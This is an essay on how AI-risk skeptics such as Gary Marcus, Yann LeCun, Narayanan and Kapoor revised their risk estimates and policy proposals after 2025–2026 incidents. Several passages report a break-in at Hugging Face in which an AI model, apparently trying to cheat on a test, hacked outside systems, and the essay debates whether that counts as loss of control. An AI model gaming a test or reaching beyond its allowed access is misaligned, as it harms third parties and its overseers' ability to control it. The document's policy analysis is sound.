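Marcus's own concessions further weaken the case for his estimate. He puts the chance that Musk will have a billion robots in use this decade at "near zero" and says it is not much higher for the next. The robots can therefore add very little to the 3 percent before 2040. The rest has to come from later decades, for which he offers no forecast, or from military AI, which would more likely cause a catastrophe that some people survive. He also noted that Musk's political influence was shrinking quickly.

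### What has Marcus said since?

In 2026 Marcus applied the same reasoning to other people, so his argument no longer depends on Musk. The US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had quarrelled with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who did not want the company's AI used for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human oversight. Hegseth turned to OpenAI, which signed a contract that Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus warned that governments were starting to use plainly unreliable technology in war, which could accidentally escalate conflicts and kill thousands or even millions of people. He describes a catastrophe but doesn't mention extinction.

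Marcus blames part of this on the people who warn of doom. He argues that, by insisting superhuman AI was almost here, they convinced investors and the White House that language models were vital, and so enriched the companies they feared. He is probably right that such talk brings publicity, but the companies also had fast-growing products to sell, and he doesn't try to separate the two effects.

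The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face could have been a reason for Marcus to raise his estimate again. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers considered it the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. Marcus disagreed, writing that the system had followed instructions, formed no goal or motive of its own, and was only trying to cheat on a test. He also thought the safeguards that OpenAI had switched off might have prevented the attack. Still, he called it a wake-up call, expected more incidents like it, and said that nobody could guarantee the safeguards would hold. It also persuaded him that the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos were "no fluke".

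Marcus's distinction between following instructions and forming goals is less reassuring than it sounds, because an affected company suffers the same damage either way. His own 2025 argument implies that motive shouldn't matter much, since he feared a powerful system under poor control.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought Coxon had truthfully described what people inside the companies believe, but he rejected Coxon's prediction. He wrote that machines are not trying to take over the world and won't be any time soon. He added that he had never seen anyone explain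 convincingly how a superintelligent AI with a motive would kill every last person.

That is a fair demand, and his own 2025 post doesn't meet it. The post explains how a reckless owner could lose control of an enormous fleet of robots, but not how the robots would find everyone or why people couldn't disable them.

Marcus has since turned his attention back to ordinary harm and to deaths on a smaller scale. On 5 October, he predicted that AI would cost lives and said it was not enough for the companies to police themselves (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). Later that month, there was a wave of hacking that some people called "Black October". According to Mowshowitz's *AI #191*, on the worst day, news of a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that much of the web relies on, leaked a day before a fix was ready. In *Will Generative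 AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) added the hacks to a list of harms that includes fake pornography, phishing, disinformation and surveillance. He doesn't appear to have published a new p(doom) since July 2025.

### Did he change his mind about AI or about people?

Marcus raised his estimate mostly because of people rather than the technology. He thought that language models were unreliable and hard to control both before and after July 2025. The Grok episode gave him a vivid new example, but it changed his estimate of how carelessly a powerful owner might behave. His reasons for hope in the 2025 post fit this reading. Only one of the three, better methods of alignment, concerns the technology. He also hoped that Musk would go back to worrying about AI, and that someone would "come to their senses" and stop putting language models into military systems.

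Marcus had already expressed some distrust of the owners in the June 2023 interview. In a passage that TerraDaily carried, he warned that the big companies "are not necessarily interested in the rest of us". He expected them to be selfish then, but by July 2025 he also thought that one of their leaders might be willing to risk everyone's lives.

His opinion of the technology did change a little in 2026, when the break-in convinced him that AI had become very good at hacking. By his own argument this should matter, because an AI that can break into other companies' computers can gain power that its owner never gave it. He has not yet said whether it changes his 3 percent estimate.

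## Did the incidents change which rules the skeptics wanted?

When Marcus raised his estimate of the likelihood of doom in July 2025, he also published a list of rules, most of which he had asked for two years earlier. LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor had also settled on their main policies before the worst incidents. The clearest changes came after the July 2026 break-in, though LeCun still hasn't changed which policies he supports.

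| Person | Date | Position | Did an incident prompt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | March 2023 | Pause training of the most powerful systems for six months | Perhaps partly; Sydney had misbehaved a month earlier |
| | May–June 2023 | Safety reviews, licences, audits, a US agency and an international one | Mostly not |
| | July 2025 | Liability, audits, malpractice standards, treaties | Grok was the occasion, but most of the list was older |
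| | September 2026 | Open to a pause of several years; calls for a boycott | Indirectly, through what AI researchers said after the break-in |
| LeCun | October 2023 | Regulate uses of AI, not research | No |
| | August 2024 | Reject California's SB 1047 | No |
| | 2025–2026 | Keep open models legal and widely available | No |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | March 2024 | Put the main defences outside the model | No |
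| | April 2025 | Resilience instead of limits on who may have AI | No |
| | November 2025 | Independent audits during training | Probably not |
| | September 2026 | More research on control, and changes to make companies use it | Yes, the break-in |

### What Marcus had already asked for

Marcus says his interest in international AI projects began in 2017, when he used a New York Times article to propose a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. The proposal got little response. In spring 2023, he and Anka Reuel called for an international agency in The Economist. Just before the Senate hearing that May, Altman told Marcus he liked the idea. Marcus replied that Altman should tell the Senate, and was amazed when he did.

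At the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which two or three rules they would impose. *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* records that Marcus put the safety review first and a "nimble monitoring agency" second. The agency would follow products after release and could recall them. According to The Decoder, he also supported licences for models above a certain level of risk and thought lawsuits under existing law covered too little and took too long.

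A month later, in *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) asked for random or periodic audits, paid for by the companies, with some means of enforcement. He also wrote, eight months before the teenager Sewell Setzer died, that he didn't immediately see a way to guarantee that chatbots would be safe for teenagers.

When Marcus called for "liability, auditing, standards of malpractice, international treaties" after the Grok episode, he had already been calling for auditing and international rules for two years, and his 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley* has a chapter on liability. Only the malpractice standards seem new, and he didn't explain how they would work. The Grok episode gave him a good example of why voluntary agreements fail, because xAI had ignored conventions that its competitors mostly followed.

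Marcus's position moved further in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a bill to pause AI development in the United States and ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed a permanent ban by one country but thought a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for several years. In 2023 he had signed a letter asking for a six-month pause.

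Six days later, *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) called on the public to stop using the technology. Marcus was reacting mainly to statements by AI researchers, including Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction and a similarly candid post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, about alignment being unsolved. He suspected that some of this was marketing and repeated that he didn't worry much about extinction. His position is consistent, because someone can think Hubinger's estimate is far too high and still object to a company continuing without a plan when its staff believe that estimate.

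The incidents probably contributed indirectly. Fortune (2026) reported that they had spooked many researchers inside the companies, and Marcus was quoting those researchers. But his basic demand for outside enforcement hasn't changed. When technology executives met President Trump on 29 September 2026, he said roughly what he had told the Senate in 2023 in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026).

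### LeCun's rule and the case it misses

LeCun wants governments to regulate what people do with AI, not research or the models themselves. In an October 2023 Financial Times interview, he accused his rivals of seeking regulatory capture and called regulating AI research counterproductive.

LeCun objected to California's SB 1047. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), the bill would have required developers of large models, and the companies that supplied their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. Fortune (2024) reported opponents' complaint that the bill focused on models rather than uses, leaving developers afraid of being held liable for whatever their customers did. In August 2024 LeCun warned that without open-source AI, Meta would be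 fine but start-ups "will just die", which he called "pretty apocalyptic". The Nation (2024), which quoted him, argued that critics were badly misdescribing the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so its effects were never tested.

By then the Arup fraud and the Biden robocall had already happened. Neither gave LeCun a reason to reconsider, because both were uses of AI and both were already illegal. His rule would even allow strict regulation of companion chatbots for children, since those are products.

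LeCun has defended open models in much the same terms ever since. Observer's *Meta's Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension* (2025) reports that in July 2025 he said restrictions would only delay America's rivals. He was less worried about AI behaving badly than about it mediating everything people read and do online, so he wanted many different systems for people to choose from. He also hoped that countries would train models together. By June 2026, when he attacked the American limits on Anthropic's models, he was supporting an open project along those lines called Tapestry. According to TechCentral.ie, he said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no."

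The break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case for his rule. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the recent incidents were "totally preventable". He said that the agents had done what people asked, in test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed", and that many AI companies didn't understand cybersecurity.

If he is right, a law requiring companies to secure their test environments would have been useful. But OpenAI was testing its models, one of them unreleased, and testing is part of research and development, so a law that regulated only applications would not have covered it. LeCun could reply that hacking is already illegal and that a company should pay for the damage its experiments do to others. That is reasonable, but it relies on punishing the company afterwards, and the damage here happened to be small.

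He has also continued to allege regulatory capture. According to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026), he wrote on 22 November that Amodei had been exaggerating the dangers since GPT-2 to make open models illegal and stay in control. This seems inconsistent with his remark to Forlini that Amodei was "deluded", which implies that Amodei believes what he says. Amodei had said in July 2026 that Anthropic never advocated a ban on open models, but Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, written by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, reports that the company has lobbied for restrictions on them.

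### Why Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor also defend open models, but they say more about what governments should do instead of restricting them. They start from a claim they made in their newsletter in March 2024, that safety is not a property of an AI model. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. The difference lies in who receives the email and what it links to, so the better defences are downstream of the model, in spam filters, browsers and banks' payment checks.

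Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute extended this into a general policy of resilience in April 2025. They borrow the term from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who define it as a system's capacity to deal with harm. Their version includes both limiting the damage when harm occurs and making it less likely that a shock leads to harm. A shock might be the theft of a powerful model or a sudden improvement in AI's ability to help bioterrorists.

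Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four groups. The first protects society in general, such as through support for a free press and fair labor markets. The second builds the capacity to respond, through research, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, and more technical experts in government. The third contains direct precautions, which are early warning systems, mandatory reports of adverse events, legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers, and help for defenders who want to use AI. They think the measures in these three groups are worth having whatever happens to AI.

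The fourth group of measures is riskier. It includes promoting competition (partly through open models), making AI widely available for defence, and having several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if anyone ever built one. They still cautiously recommend them, and want governments to be ready to change course.

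They reject the alternative, nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people or countries can get powerful AI. Examples include licences to build it, export controls on chips and bans on open models. They think these limits will fail because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive.

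They also think trying to keep AI scarce would do harm. If a few companies supply everyone's AI, one flaw in a model becomes a flaw in thousands of products, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. Fewer outsiders could study the models closely. And a society that relied on this scarcity would be badly prepared when someone leaked a model. For bioweapons, they would rather restrict dangerous materials and equipment, which works against terrorists whether or not they use AI.

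The weakest part of this argument is the step from "limits will eventually fail" to "limits aren't worth having". LeCun makes the same step when he says rivals will get access after a delay. A six-month delay can be valuable if defenders use it to fix the flaws a new model can find.

The July 2026 break-in gave some evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's side. Platformer reports that Hugging Face used Chinese open models to defend itself because it couldn't use the leading American ones, whose cybersecurity abilities the Trump administration had made companies limit as a condition of release. The restriction therefore hampered the victim and not the attackers. But Platformer points out that if anyone could download a model as good at hacking as Mythos, attackers might gain more from it than defenders.

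### What if society can't recover?

Resilience works only if society survives a failure in good enough shape to recover and learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares make the extreme version of this objection when they argue that humanity gets only one try with superintelligence, but the objection also applies to an engineered pandemic that kills a large share of the population.

With some invented figures, suppose AI causes 50 serious shocks in a decade and each has a 1 percent chance of ending in a disaster that nobody can undo. If the shocks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is:

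1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 40 percent

Restrictions that halved the number of shocks would reduce the total risk from about 40 percent to about 22 percent. Defences that halved the danger of each shock would have almost the same effect. So the objection doesn't show that resilience is useless, as long as the defences are in place before the shock. The same calculation can account for Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about nonproliferation. If restrictions halve the number of shocks but leave society so unprepared that each is twice as dangerous, the total risk returns to about 40 percent.

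Nobody knows the real numbers, and they may not stay constant. If *AI 2027* is right that ordinary defences will eventually stop working, the danger of each shock will rise steeply.

The objection is most damaging to their advice on open models. They want governments to be ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that after an uncontrolled release the model is "entirely out of your hands". Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let everyone publish any open model they like and prevent catastrophic misuse, including cyberattacks. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the law should protect the targets instead. That may be enough for a hospital's computers, if the hospital has the money and the time, but it's a lot to rely on when a release is permanent.

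### What both sides signed

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor announced that they were working on a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team. They wrote in AI as Normal Technology that agreeing on policy mattered more to them than agreeing on beliefs. The statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, wrote the first draft, and Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it in Asterisk on 12 November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

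Much of the agreement depends on the term "strong AGI", by which they mean AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides accepted that:

- AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but wouldn't be one if strong AGI arrived within the next decade.
- AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, yet may still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.
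- Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, and AI will be at least as important as the internet.
- Alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
- Current AI shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centers.
- Leading developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test models during and after training, and whistleblowers and outside researchers need more protection.
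- Governments need their own experts to follow what the industry is doing.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- Very rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

The two sides still disagreed about whether control without alignment would keep working as AI became superhuman. But the list would rule out much of what companies were doing at the time, and some of it was a bigger concession for Narayanan and Kapoor than for their co-authors. Two months earlier, they had told readers to worry less about the speed of AI development because the risks arise in deployment. The list includes auditing models during training and watching for secret progress, which are precautions against risks that arise before deployment.

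After the break-in, they said they had paid too little attention to what could go wrong while companies develop and test models. But they had signed up to two of the relevant precautions eight months earlier, which matters for dating their change of mind. The earlier statement doesn't cite any incident as a reason. It came out a day before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, so the disclosure can't have been the cause.

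Some of their own work on early warning also predates the break-in. In September 2025 they planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a system that detects when agents become capable enough to have large effects in a field. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper from February of that year in which they and others proposed measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. If two agents each complete 90 percent of tasks, but one always fails at the same kind of task and the other fails at random, only the first is easy to supervise. The break-in made such research more urgent and prompted their new request for organisational changes that would make companies use what researchers already know.

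### New laws and calls to slow down

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, a milder law than SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. None of the four appears to have responded to it in detail. The law closely resembles what Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended that April, and it requires much less than Marcus wanted. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* raises a problem with the plan to start with transparency and add stricter rules once there is more evidence. Even this law passed almost three years after ChatGPT's release, which is a bad sign if dangerous AI is only a year or two away, but much less alarming on Narayanan and Kapoor's slower timetable.

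The four were apparently just as quiet about the October 2025 statement on superintelligence organised by the Future of Life Institute. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe, and strong public support. Marcus's later objection to the Sanders–Casar bill doesn't obviously apply to the statement, because its prohibition was conditional and he accepts a temporary pause. Narayanan and Kapoor have a different problem with any such ban, because they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. A British bill from September 2026 might suit them a little better, because its definition concerns power rather than intelligence. Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that could disempower state authorities.

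Calls to slow down came from inside the industry in 2026. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. On 12 September Amodei published a plan to pace that development. Its most concrete proposal would give outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops so they could monitor safety from within (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate with help from democratic governments, and wanted those governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

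Amodei said he hadn't needed such a plan in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or do much deceiving or hacking, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. This is a good answer to people who feared a takeover in 2023, but it doesn't address the concern of Marcus, who supported a pause then because companies were releasing unreliable products with almost no rules.

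Kokotajlo and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had by then gone well beyond the joint statement. Kokotajlo wants a law requiring AI researchers to post information about their training runs in a public database that anyone could monitor in real time. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan Larsen presented for a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would stretch the approach to superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

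Narayanan and Kapoor don't appear to have said whether they support Amodei's plan. They could easily accept its outside evaluators, who would do much of what the joint statement asks of auditors. An agreement among a few leading companies to control the pace would be harder for them to accept, because they distrust concentration and have argued that slow adoption already gives society time. But since the break-in at Hugging Face, the speed at which companies produce new models to test also matters, and Narayanan and Kapoor's policy doesn't yet address it.
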